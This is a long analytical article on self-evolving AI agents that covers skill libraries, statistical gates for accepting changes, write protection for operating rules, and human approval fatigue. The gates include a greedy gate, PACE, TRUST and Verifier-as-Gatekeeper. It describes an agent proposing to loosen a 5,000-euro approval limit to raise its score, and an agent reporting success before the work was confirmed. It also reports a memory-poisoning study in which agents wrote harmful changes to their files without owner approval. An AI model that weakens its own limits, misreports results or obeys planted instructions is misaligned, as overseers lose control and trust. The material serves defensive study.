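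CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a tutorial for data scientists, describes a small test of this behaviour. The tester asked Hermes to fix a broken program for training a statistical model. Hermes, using a 30-billion-parameter model on the tester's own machine, fixed it in 14 tool calls. Without being asked, it then saved a data-cleaning skill that covered the problems it had met, such as numbers stored as text with commas.

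The repaired program reported an accuracy of 100%, but it scored the model on its training data, so that figure could not show whether the model would work on new data. Hermes had done what the tester asked, and the program ran, so nothing in the run indicated a problem. CodeCut did not try the skill on a second task, so the test shows that Hermes writes plausible skills unprompted, but not whether they help.

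### Duplicates, stale skills and context cost

An agent that saves a skill after every new problem soon has several for the same job. It may then load the worse of two duplicates, or a fix may reach only one of them. Other skills stop working when a tool or website changes.

Skills also take up context, the text a model reads at each step. Hermes first loads only a list of names and short descriptions, about 3,000 tokens, and opens the full text of a skill when a task needs it. The list grows with every skill, and an opened skill stays in the context for the rest of the session. Methods that put all their lessons in the prompt use tokens on them at every step. When Lin and colleagues tested ACE on SWE-bench-verified with a playbook learned from other tasks, it used 29% more tokens than the starting harness and solved slightly fewer tasks.

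Nous Research built the Curator to keep the agent's skills from piling up. By default, it runs when at least seven days have passed since the last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30. An earlier version of Nous Research's documentation gave these periods as 30 and 90 days. The agent no longer sees an archived skill, but the owner can restore it. The Curator skips pinned skills and any skill named in a scheduled job.

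The Curator can also merge overlapping skills. A language model reads the collection and decides which skills to keep, patch, combine or archive, which typically takes 50 to 100 model calls. This step is now off by default because of its cost and how much it can change. CodeCut tried it in preview mode with three skills written to overlap, and the model correctly proposed merging them into a more general one. Real duplicates would probably be harder to recognise, since they may share most steps but differ in one that matters.

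The Curator archives and merges only skills that the background review created, unless the owner hands over others. Skills that the agent writes during a conversation count as the user's own. In an example status report from Nous Research, the Curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone.

Lack of use is a crude sign that a skill has lost its value. If the background review writes a skill for closing the year's accounts, the agent might use it only in January. The Curator would archive it in February or March, and the agent would have to work out the procedure again the next January unless someone had pinned or restored the skill.

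Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, propose a more detailed examination. They describe the accumulated defects of a skill library as technical debt, the software term for shortcuts that make later work harder. SkillOps records what each skill needs before it can run, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. It then gives each skill five scores between 0 and 1:

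- **Utility (U):** the share of recent tasks that used the skill successfully
- **Redundancy (R):** the relative size of the group of equivalent skills it belongs to
- **Compatibility (C):** the share of its links to other skills in which one skill's output suits the next one's input
- **Failure risk (F):** its recorded failure rate
- **Validation gap (G):** 1 if the skill has no check on its result, and 0 if it has one

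With equal weights that add up to 1, a skill's health is

(U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)) / 5

and the library's health is the average over all its skills. Suppose the invoice skill succeeds in 90% of recent tasks and fails in 10%, has a check and no duplicates, and fits the skills around it. Its health is (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 1) / 5 = 0.96. The year-end skill, unused but otherwise sound, would score 0.8. SkillOps would keep it, because it retires a skill only if its utility is low and a duplicate exists. The other actions are to merge duplicates, repair a failing skill, add a missing check, and add a converter between two skills whose formats don't match.

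The failure score covers only recorded failures, so a skill that often failed silently could still look healthy.

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a library of 200 skills. An agent built around SkillOps completed 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. Without the maintenance step, it completed 71.9%. The benefit was much smaller when they cleaned the library and gave it to seven other agents, whose success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. An operator who adds SkillOps to an existing agent should expect a gain closer to those smaller figures.

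Even those figures may not hold for a real library. The 200 skills came from a curated collection, and Song and colleagues made larger libraries by adding deliberately damaged copies. None of the skills had accumulated over months of an agent's own work. The main SkillOps agent also received the correct details of each task, such as which object to move. A deployed agent would have to work those out for itself.

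SkillOps maintains skills with almost no model calls and can process 2,000 of them in under a second. Its fixed rules find duplicates by comparing code, so they can miss two skills that do the same job in different ways. The Curator's merging step can recognise such pairs, as it did in CodeCut's preview, but a model then has to decide which differences between them matter.

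## Testing a changed skill before it takes effect

The Curator and SkillOps clean up a library of skills already in use. A gate instead withholds each new or revised skill from the agent until it passes a test. The result is less certain than that of an ordinary software test, because the same model with the same skill may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, a gate they developed at Tencent. They argue that an agent's own skills can lower its performance, which they call contamination, and that an operator must stop a harmful skill before the agent first reads it.

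### Three kinds of contamination

Shang and colleagues measure the effect of adding skills as a gain:

g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M)

M is the set of skills the agent already has, A is the set being added, and R is the agent's success rate on held-out tasks.

**Individual contamination** occurs when a single skill has a negative gain. For example, a skill that made the invoice agent skip the second page of every invoice would do harm by itself.

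**Combinatorial contamination** occurs when skills that are harmless separately do harm together. Suppose one skill tells the invoice agent to round totals to whole euros, and another tells it to set aside any invoice whose total differs from the purchase order by even a cent. Rounding is harmless if the agent tolerates small differences, and so is the strict comparison if totals are exact. With both skills, the agent would set aside almost every invoice that includes cents.

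**Systemic contamination** is the effect on the whole pool of skills. As the pool grows, the agent's success rate rises to a peak and then falls.

A flawed skill can also affect skills the agent writes later. The agent reads its existing skills while writing new ones, so it can carry a mistake into a new skill that contains no reference to the old one. Shang and colleagues found that deleting the harmful skills afterwards recovered little of the lost performance, and they give this as the main reason for testing skills in advance.

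### From Cold to Hot

Verifier-as-Gatekeeper sorts skills into three tiers, called Cold, Warm and Hot. A skill moves through them as follows:

1. The agent writes a skill after a task. The skill starts as Cold, which means that the software stores it but the agent cannot see it.
2. A program checks the format, including required fields such as the skill's name and the condition for using it.
3. The agent attempts a set of held-out tasks with its current skills, and again with the new skill added. The new skill passes this replay if the success rate does not fall.
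4. A language model reads the skill once and looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice. A skill that has passed all three checks becomes Warm.
5. The software builds a set of Hot skills, starting from nothing. It repeatedly adds the Warm skill that most improves the agent's success rate with the whole set, and stops when no remaining skill improves it. Only Hot skills appear in the agent's instructions.

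A skill can pass the replay even if it makes no difference, because it may still help in combination with others. The last step, however, requires a measured improvement.

Adding one skill at a time is called greedy selection. It takes far less testing than trying every possible set, since 15 Warm skills can form 32,768 sets, but it can miss the best one. If two skills help only when the agent has both, neither improves the score when tested alone, so the software never adds either.

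### Results over five rounds

Shang and colleagues tested the gate on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks that the PILOT experiments also used. They divided its 89 tasks into 50 for learning, 14 for the gate's replays and 25 for a final test. In each of five rounds, an agent using the model Hy3 attempted every learning task three times and wrote skills from its runs. With only three general skills written by people, the agent solved 46% of the learning tasks. The table shows its success on the same tasks after it began writing its own skills.

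| Round | Success without gate | Skills without gate | Success with gate | Hot skills with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

They then removed one part of the gate at a time. The final success rate fell from 72% to 62% without the replay, 64% without the joint selection, 68% without the model review, and 70% without the format check. Without joint selection, the agent ended up with 58 skills instead of 37 and performed worse, which fits the idea that individually harmless skills can conflict.

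The final 37 skills also helped on other tasks and with other models. On the 25 test tasks, Hy3 improved from 32% to 44%, and four models that had played no part in writing the skills improved by 8 to 16 points. On a second benchmark, InterCode NL2Bash, where the agent turns a written request into a single shell command, Hy3's score rose from 57.5% with the starting skills to 69.0% with the gated ones.

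### How strong the evidence is

The rise to 72% was measured on the same 50 tasks the agent used to write its skills. Shang and colleagues call these figures an optimistic upper bound and describe the 25 test tasks as the honest estimate. Hy3's 12-point gain on those 25 tasks amounts to three tasks. The test compares the gated skills only with the three starting skills, so it cannot show whether the agent would have done as well without a gate.

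The second benchmark does include that comparison, and the difference is much smaller. The 179 ungated skills raised the score by 8.0 points, and the 37 gated ones raised it by 11.5. The 3.5-point gap is seven tasks out of 200. If the two sets of skills were equally good and the results were independent, a gap at least that large would appear nearly half the time. Shang and colleagues suggest that contamination does less damage on short tasks, where the agent uses few skills. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

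Even on the learning tasks, the confidence intervals overlap in every round. In the last round, they run from about 37% to 63% without the gate and from 58% to 83% with it. The difference could still be real, since equally good agents would differ by at least 22 points only about 2% of the time. The decline without the gate, from 62% to 50%, is less certain. It amounts to six tasks, and chance would produce a change that large more than one time in five.

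Shang and colleagues rely on the shape of the two curves instead, arguing that 50 tasks could not produce such different trends by chance. But if an agent's true success rate stayed the same for all five rounds, random variation would still produce a rise to a single peak followed by a decline about 12% of the time, and a rise in every round less than 1% of the time. The steady improvement with the gate is therefore better supported than the collapse without it. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 62% in round 2 and 60% in round 3, the reverse of the totals it reports.

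Shang and colleagues also understate how much computation the gate needs. They write that the replay requires no calls to a language model, but the replay runs the agent, which calls its model at every step. They may mean that no model has to judge the result. Without a gate, the agent wrote about 35 skills in the first round. Replaying each one once on 14 tasks would take 490 attempts, compared with the 150 attempts the agent made at the learning tasks in that round.

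At the reported average of 0.77 million tokens per attempt, those replays would use about 380 million tokens. The gated agent used 0.3 million fewer tokens per attempt than the ungated one in that round, so it would save as many tokens as the replays used after roughly 1,300 tasks. The format check would reduce the tokens used for replays by rejecting some skills first, and repeating the replays would increase them.

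The joint selection may also need more joint replays than the paper's stated maximum of 14 for 15 Warm skills. Fourteen is enough to try the skills once in a fixed order, but comparing all the remaining skills after each addition could take 105.

### How often a replay gives the wrong answer

A harmful skill can pass a replay, and a harmless one can fail it. Suppose the agent attempts each of the 14 tasks three times with the new skill and three times without it, for 42 runs in each condition. Suppose too that the runs are independent and the agent normally succeeds 60% of the time.

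A skill that cuts the true success rate to 50% would still score at least as well as the old version about 21% of the time, and the gate would accept it. With only 14 runs of each version, the gate would accept such a skill more than a third of the time. It would also reject a skill that makes no difference about 46% of the time, because the skill would score lower by chance.

More runs reduce the first kind of error. Accepting the harmful skill only about 5% of the time takes

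n = 1.645² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 133 runs per arm

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a bell curve on one side, and 0.1 is the loss that the gate should detect. A loss of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many runs.

Extra runs do not help the neutral skill, because it is as likely to score slightly below the old version as slightly above it, however many runs there are. The gate therefore has to tolerate a small measured loss, called a non-inferiority margin. If it accepted any skill that scored no more than 5 points below the old version, it could keep both error rates near 5%, but only with about 525 runs of each version.

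The assumption of independent runs also matters because three attempts at one task provide less evidence about other tasks than single attempts at three different tasks. If a skill gives bad advice about databases and none of the 14 tasks involves a database, the gate will accept it even after a thousand runs. An operator therefore gains more from adding varied tasks than from repeating the same ones.

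The joint selection has a different weakness, because it picks the highest of several noisy scores. If none of the 15 Warm skills made a difference and each score came from 42 runs, the highest-scoring skill would still appear to raise the success rate by about 13 points. At least one skill would beat the current set about nine times in ten.

### Why held-out tasks wear out

These error rates apply to a single decision on tasks not used in earlier decisions. A self-evolving agent makes many decisions, usually with the same tasks. Each accepted skill did well on those tasks partly because it was useful and partly by luck, and it influences the skills the agent writes next. After enough rounds, the skills do better on the held-out tasks than on other work. This can happen even if the agent learns only whether its score went up.

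*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a greedy gate, which keeps any change that raises the score on a fixed set of tasks. Small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems, and another model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate scored every edit on the same 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether the edit had helped. When the models' answers varied from one attempt to the next and no large improvement was available, the gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of these did not help, and one model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started.

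A larger set of tasks slows this process but does not stop it, because the number of decisions keeps growing. Using new tasks for each decision would solve the problem, but few operators have a steady supply of tasks with known answers. An operator can at least set aside some tasks that no gate ever uses, as Shang and colleagues did with their 25. If scores rise on the gate's tasks but not on the reserved ones, the gate's tasks are no longer a reliable test.

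### Gates with a stated error rate

ZayxShawn's own gate, also called PACE, limits the chance of accepting a change that does not help. It treats the comparison as a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the task.
3. If only the new version succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the old version succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
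4. Accept the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore check the wealth after every task, and stop early when the evidence is clear, without exceeding that limit. In an ordinary test, repeated checks would make a false acceptance more likely.

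Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5^8 ≈ 26. The invoice agent's replay included only three invoices that the new skill read correctly and the old one did not. Those three wins would have brought the wealth to about 3.4, so PACE would have rejected the repair even though it worked. The company could have made more test cases by converting old invoices to the continental number format.

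In another experiment, ZayxShawn gave two of the models a harmful instruction and let the proposer suggest removing it. PACE accepted the removal and nothing else. The greedy gate also found the improvement, but 30% to 42% of the edits it accepted did not help. With a less harmful instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate gained 18, so PACE can miss part of a modest improvement.

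PACE's 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so the gate may accept about five of every 100 proposed changes that do not help. The guarantee also does not fully cover the reuse of tasks, since earlier results influence which changes the agent proposes. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run. They replace the proof that *Goedel Machines* requires before a rewrite with a statistical test, and they give each test a share of one error budget:

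α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that does not help, and α_k is the chance of error allowed in the k-th test. If δ is 5%, α_k is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The values of α_k never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run.

The tests become harder to pass as the budget shrinks. By one formula in the paper, about 2,700 paired results are enough for a 95% chance of accepting a 10-point improvement in the first test, and about 4,100 in the tenth. Some tests need fewer, but by this formula 14 tasks are far too few for such a guarantee.

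Wu and colleagues tried their budgeted method on a program for numerical calculation, with 40 proposed changes in each of 2,000 runs. A quick screening test adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The budgeted method adopted none, and the final share of problems solved rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed almost nine times as many comparisons. A simpler method that allowed a 5% error in each test also adopted no bad changes, with less testing. The experiment therefore supports careful testing in general more than a budget for the whole run.

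Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, chose a less strict target. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss, so some harmful changes can pass as long as enough good ones do too. In the experiments, the limit was 30%, and a loss of 10 points or more counted as unacceptable.

With the default settings for a 30-round run, TRUST allows an error of 1% in the first round, so its measure of evidence has to reach 100. Each accepted change makes the next one easier to accept. After one acceptance, the allowed error rises to 2% and the evidence has to reach 50. A language model can shift more of the budget towards proposals that look promising, but the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong.

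Gao and colleagues compared five gates on question-answering and programming tasks, with two models and 30 rounds of changes. The gates used 200 tasks, and the researchers measured the true effect of the changes on another 300. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. The last two columns show the share of accepted changes that did not help and the share of helpful changes that the gate accepted.

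| Gate | Final gain | Accepted but no help | Helpful and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Whole-run budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Whole-run budget, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The whole-run budgets blocked almost every change, so the agents hardly improved. TRUST gained the most, but the greedy gate was only about a point behind despite all the bad changes it accepted. Agents under the greedy gate were less stable, though: their largest drop from an earlier performance level averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 under TRUST. An operator whose agent runs unattended may care more about that difference than about the final score.

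TRUST also corrects for task reuse by requiring better results on tasks it has used before. In the main experiments, the correction reduced the tolerated loss on those tasks from 10 points to 8. With the correction off, 23.3% of the accepted changes on one benchmark did not help, compared with 10% at the normal setting and none at a stronger one. The guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as the real bias, which Gao and colleagues have no method for measuring.

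Tolerated losses can also add up. Three accepted changes that each lower an agent's success rate by 9 points could lower it by 27 points in total, even though no single change would count as unacceptable. Wu and colleagues point out that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this gradual decline in medical prediction software in 2021 and called it bio-creep. An operator can guard against it by also comparing each new version with the original.

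*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a gate can reuse the same tasks indefinitely if the operator decides in advance which versions the agent could ever reach and limits their capacity, a measure of how many different patterns they could fit. The gate must also accept a change only if the measured error rate falls by at least 2ε plus a chosen minimum improvement. The value ε is large enough to cover the gap between the measured and true error rates for every possible version at once, so the agent cannot pass by finding a version that scores well by chance.

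In the simplest case, with N possible versions, n tasks and a failure chance of δ, a standard formula gives

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 possible versions and δ at 5%, the error rate on a 14-task test would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Even with 1,000 tasks, it would have to fall by about 15 points. Skills written in ordinary language allow far more than 1,000 versions, and finding a usable measure of capacity for real agents is still an open problem.

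The guarantees from Wu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues also hold only if the agent cannot control the gate, just as it cannot control the final assessment in Wei and colleagues' scheme. For Wu and colleagues, the agent must also have no control over the record of how much of the error budget has been used.

### A gate that only reads the text

Replays on this scale take a lot of compute, and some developers have a model read the change instead. SkillPivot, the method in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, gives a reviewing model the old and new versions of a skill. The model gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for whether the new text keeps the useful rules of the old one and one for whether the added advice states a general principle instead of patching the particular tasks that failed. The change takes effect only if both scores are at least 0.5.

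A reviewer can catch mistakes that a replay would probably miss. If a revision of the invoice skill deleted the instructions for credit notes, a reviewer comparing the two texts could see the deletion, while a replay would reveal it only if its tasks included a credit note. But reading a skill does not show what the agent will do. A reviewer might accept advice to resend a payment after a timeout because it sounds sensible and general, without realising that the bank could carry out both requests.

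SkillPivot's overall results are good. In the six-group test described earlier, its average score on ToolQA benchmark questions reached 59.4% once the agent had learned from every group. On WildClawBench, the score rose from 34.4% to 73.0% over six rounds, though in each round the agent learned from the same tasks that were used to measure its improvement. Much of the gain may come from other parts of the method, especially a stronger model that takes over failed runs and shows how to finish them.

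In a separate test of the gate, accuracy on some groups of questions was slightly higher without the review, probably because the reviewer had rejected some useful changes. The paper argues that the review prevents bad rules from accumulating over a longer period, but the experiment was too short to show this. In Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, removing the model review lowered the score by 4 points, or two of the 50 learning tasks. There is therefore little evidence that a reading gate improves an agent, although a single model call costs far less than hundreds of runs.

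### Trial release

An operator can also test a changed skill on a small share of real work while the old version handles the rest, as engineers have long done when releasing ordinary software. Live work supplies new tasks every day, so repeated testing doesn't make the results less reliable, as it does with a fixed set of tasks. Feng, Emerson and Simon likewise based approval of changes to medical software on data collected after the changes had been proposed.

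Suppose the invoice company gives a new skill two of its 20 invoices each night, chosen at random. If the skill fails on 10% of invoices, the company must test it on 29 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes 15 nights. If the skill handled all 20 invoices each night, this would take two nights. If the software detects every failure immediately, the slower trial has little benefit, because the company sees about the same number of failures before it acts.

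The trial is more useful when failures come to light late. Suppose the purchase-order check misses an error and the supplier complains five working nights later. By then, the agent would have processed 100 invoices with the new skill under a full release and made about ten mistakes, compared with ten invoices and about one mistake in the trial. The old skill also runs on the same nights, so the company can compare the two versions. If the supplier database goes down, both fail, and the company has no reason to blame the new one.

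The company could avoid even that one mistake with a shadow run, in which both skills process each invoice but the software acts only on the old skill's result. It would then review the cases where the results differ. A shadow run roughly doubles the model's work, and it cannot test what happens after the new skill's actions, such as how the agent responds when the bank rejects a payment.

Few published studies measure how well trial release works for skills that agents write themselves, so the case for it rests mainly on experience with other software. Giving the new skill only a small share of the work also does not limit the size of a single mistake. If the skill read 1,250.00 euros as 125,000, one payment could cost more than months of small errors, so the company would keep the 5,000-euro approval rule throughout the trial.

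## Human approval and write protection for operating rules

The invoice company kept its 5,000-euro approval rule while it tested the new skill. An agent that can edit its operating rules might propose changing that rule too, and a gate that measures only task success would probably accept the change.

### Why rules are harder to test than skills

Operating rules affect everything an agent does. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) groups four OpenClaw files under the agent's identity: SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md. They hold the agent's persona, values and operating rules, along with a profile of its owner, and the agent loads them at the start of every session. The company can test an invoice skill by replaying old invoices, but a fair test of a line in AGENTS.md would need examples of every kind of work the agent does, including work that comes up once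 a year.

A replay can also mislead when the rule limits what the agent may do. Such a rule keeps the agent from finishing some tasks, which lowers its success rate on ordinary days, and it helps only on the rare day when something would otherwise have gone badly wrong.

Suppose 40 of the agent's 400 monthly invoices exceed 5,000 euros. The agent asks the finance manager to approve each of these payments, but 30 of the requests time out because it sends them at night. The control code counts every timeout as a failure, so the recorded success rate is 92.5% even if the agent makes no mistakes. The agent traces the failures to the approval rule and proposes raising the threshold to 20,000 euros. Only four invoices a month exceed that amount, so even if three of those requests time out, the success rate rises to 99.25%.

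In a replay of the month's invoices, the new rule succeeds on 27 that failed under the old rule and fails on none that the old rule handled successfully. PACE, the betting gate, would accept the change after eight of those wins, or about six nights' work. More invoices would only make acceptance more certain, because the new rule does raise the success rate.

The replay will probably miss the forgeries that the rule is meant to stop. If one invoice in 5,000 is a forgery that the finance manager would spot, a month's invoices have only about an 8% chance of including one. Even if the replay included a forgery and counted its payment as a loss, two more wins would make up for it, because the gate counts invoices, not euros.

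The company could write separate tests for its limits, such as one with a forged 18,000-euro invoice that the agent must hold for approval. It would then reject any change that failed one of them, whatever the overall score. These tests protect only the limits that someone thought to test, so developers also use write protection, human approval or both.

### A fixed core beside an editable section

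Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes a program that watches another agent and revises its instructions, but leaves part of them fixed. Each run works as follows:

1. VIGIL reads up to 500 recent events from the other agent's log, typically covering 24 hours.
2. Fixed rules give each event an emotion label and an intensity between 0 and 1. A failure with a delay of 180 seconds, for example, might become frustration with an intensity of 0.9.
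3. VIGIL reduces the intensity of older events.
4. It sorts the results into strengths, opportunities and faults. Frustration or anxiety counts as a fault if its intensity is at least 0.4.
5. It rewrites a marked section of the agent's prompt. It also drafts code changes, but only saves them as proposals for a person to review.

The labels are just names for kinds of event. The intensity halves every 12 hours:

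intensity after t hours = original intensity × 0.5^(t/12)

A score of 0.9 falls to 0.45 after 12 hours and about 0.23 after 24. If VIGIL applies the 0.4 threshold to the reduced score, a single failure stops counting as a fault after about 14 hours, so an invoice failure at 11 p.m. would no longer count at 6 p.m. the next day.

Letting evidence fade suits faults that come and go, but it is a poor basis for judging a limit. If the finance manager caught a forged invoice in March, that evidence for the approval rule would disappear within days, while the timeouts would add new evidence against it every night.

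VIGIL protects the most important instructions by placing them in a core-identity block. Before it changes the prompt, it compares the new version of this block with the old one and abandons the change if even one byte differs. The check does not rely on a model's judgment.

The editable text can still contradict an unchanged core. For example, the core might require a person's approval for payments above 5,000 euros, while the editable section says that a request with no answer after an hour counts as approved. Because the core's bytes would be unchanged, the byte comparison would pass without detecting the conflict, but the model would read both instructions and might follow the second.

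The evidence for VIGIL is a case study of Robin-A, an agent that Cruz built to set reminders. In a log of 12 events, the reminders were 97 seconds late on average, and Robin-A reported success before the reminder service had confirmed anything. VIGIL identified the problem and proposed waiting for confirmation.

A programming error also crashed VIGIL's diagnostic tool during the study. VIGIL reported the error and suggested a fix, but a person had to make it. Cruz still calls the episode self-repair. Twelve events can show that the steps work together, but they are too few to show how often the diagnoses are right.

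### Changes that wait for a person

A staged write is a change that the software stores but does not apply until someone approves it. Hermes Agent saves its own skills without asking by default, but the owner can turn on a setting that stages every skill change, including deletions, changes to supporting files and changes from the background review. Nous Research suggests this setting for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned.

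The owner can list the queued changes with a one-line summary of each, see the exact differences between the old and new text, and approve or reject each change. The queue survives a restart. But the display cuts off long differences in chat applications, so an owner who reviews changes on a phone may approve text they haven't seen. The owner can also approve the whole queue with one command. A similar setting covers the agent's memory.

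An extension for OpenClaw applies the same idea to identity files. As *Persona Proposals* explains, the agent can propose changes to SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md and USER.md, but by default a person must first approve a proposal and then apply it with a second command. The agent has to supply the exact text, the observation behind it, a confidence score and references to the sessions that support it. The default limits are:

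- fewer than five proposals in the previous seven days
- a confidence score of at least 0.7
- at least ten supporting sessions
- 30 days for a person to respond, after which the proposal expires

These limits reduce the number of proposals, but they don't measure safety. The agent sets its own confidence score, and the software counts the sessions without checking whether they support the change. After ten nights of timeouts, the invoice agent could cite ten sessions to support raising the threshold. If it proposed lowering the threshold after one forged invoice, it could cite only one session, so the software would reject the proposal before anyone saw it.

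The owner can also turn on automatic application. Any proposal that meets the limits then takes effect immediately without a person's review, even though the limits are flawed. The system backs up the old file and records the change.

The approval commands are not among the agent's tools, and *Persona Proposals* states that only a person, or a process the owner controls, should run them. An agent with general command-line access might still be able to run them or edit the identity files directly. A queue is therefore safer if the operating system also denies the agent write access to those files.

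### Files the agent cannot change

NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent*, last updated in June 2026, describes such a lock in NemoClaw, software that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox (an environment with restricted access to files and the network). NVIDIA claims that the agent cannot change OpenClaw's configuration folder and that NemoClaw verifies the folder with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte almost certainly produces a different code.

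Read-only access prevents changes to the operating rules. If the rules change anyway, the stored hash reveals it, but only if the agent cannot also replace that hash.

NemoClaw also blocks network connections unless the operator has allowed them, and it locks file restrictions when it creates the sandbox. NVIDIA says that even an agent that has followed an attacker's hidden instructions cannot loosen these limits, but it gives no test results to support this claim.

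If it works, a lock like this is stronger than VIGIL's check because it limits actions as well as text. For example, if the sandbox blocks connections to unknown websites, adding text to the agent's memory will not unblock them. But locking a file has the same weakness as VIGIL's fixed core: an agent that can still write memory or skills can store advice there that contradicts the locked rules.

A lock also blocks good changes, so a person has to make them from outside the sandbox. That is reasonable for a payment limit, which should rarely change, but it would be inconvenient for USER.md, where the agent might need to record a new phone number every few weeks.

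### An OpenClaw agent that had to ask first

Wang and colleagues tested a much weaker form of protection, an instruction in AGENTS.md. It required the agent to show its owner any workspace change that could affect future behaviour, and to wait for approval before writing it. It also prohibited the agent from proposing and writing a change in the same message, and required it to take special care with email addresses, web addresses and instructions for automatic actions.

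The test used a real OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and files on a Mac Mini. The researchers sent the agent matched sets of malicious and legitimate prompts through Telegram. The malicious prompts asked it to store harmful information, such as a false habit of issuing refunds or an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. The legitimate prompts asked for ordinary updates, such as a refund policy or a contact's details.

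The table shows how often the agent changed its memory or identity files, averaged over five runs. The researchers detected changes by comparing the workspace before and after each attempt.

| Model | Malicious, no instruction | Malicious, with instruction | Legitimate, no instruction | Legitimate, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
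| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 6.2% |

The instruction reduced malicious changes by 94% and legitimate ones by almost as much. With Sonnet 4.5, malicious changes went through slightly more often than legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably tell the two apart, and that protecting the files therefore stops the agent from learning.

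That conclusion may be too strong. The instruction required the agent to stop and ask about both kinds of change, but the paper describes no step in which an owner answers. A legitimate update awaiting approval would have counted as blocked, even though a real owner could have approved it a minute later. The experiment measures how often the agent wrote without permission, so it does not show how many good updates an owner would lose.

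A written instruction alone cannot reliably prevent unapproved changes, since Sonnet 4.5 still made about one in six of the malicious changes without waiting for approval. Such changes can do serious harm later. In the main experiment, the agent carried out an average of 24.6% of harmful requests with its original files and 64.3% after the researchers tampered with its identity files.

If the agent does ask every time, the protection depends on the owner reading each proposed change carefully enough to tell good changes from bad ones.

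### How often people approve without reading

People accept almost all permission prompts from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures alone do not prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

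Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. The lower stakes don't as easily explain the decline over a session, since the environment stayed the same throughout.

Evidence from code review supports the same conclusion. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes submitted by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

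Reviewers whose approval rates for the agents' code rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that at least some were reading less closely. Approval rates for code written by people in the same repositories fell during the seven-month study, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

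Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its requests to act without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, including deleting data and changing the configuration of live systems. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

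Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that was not representative, so the exact shares may differ elsewhere.

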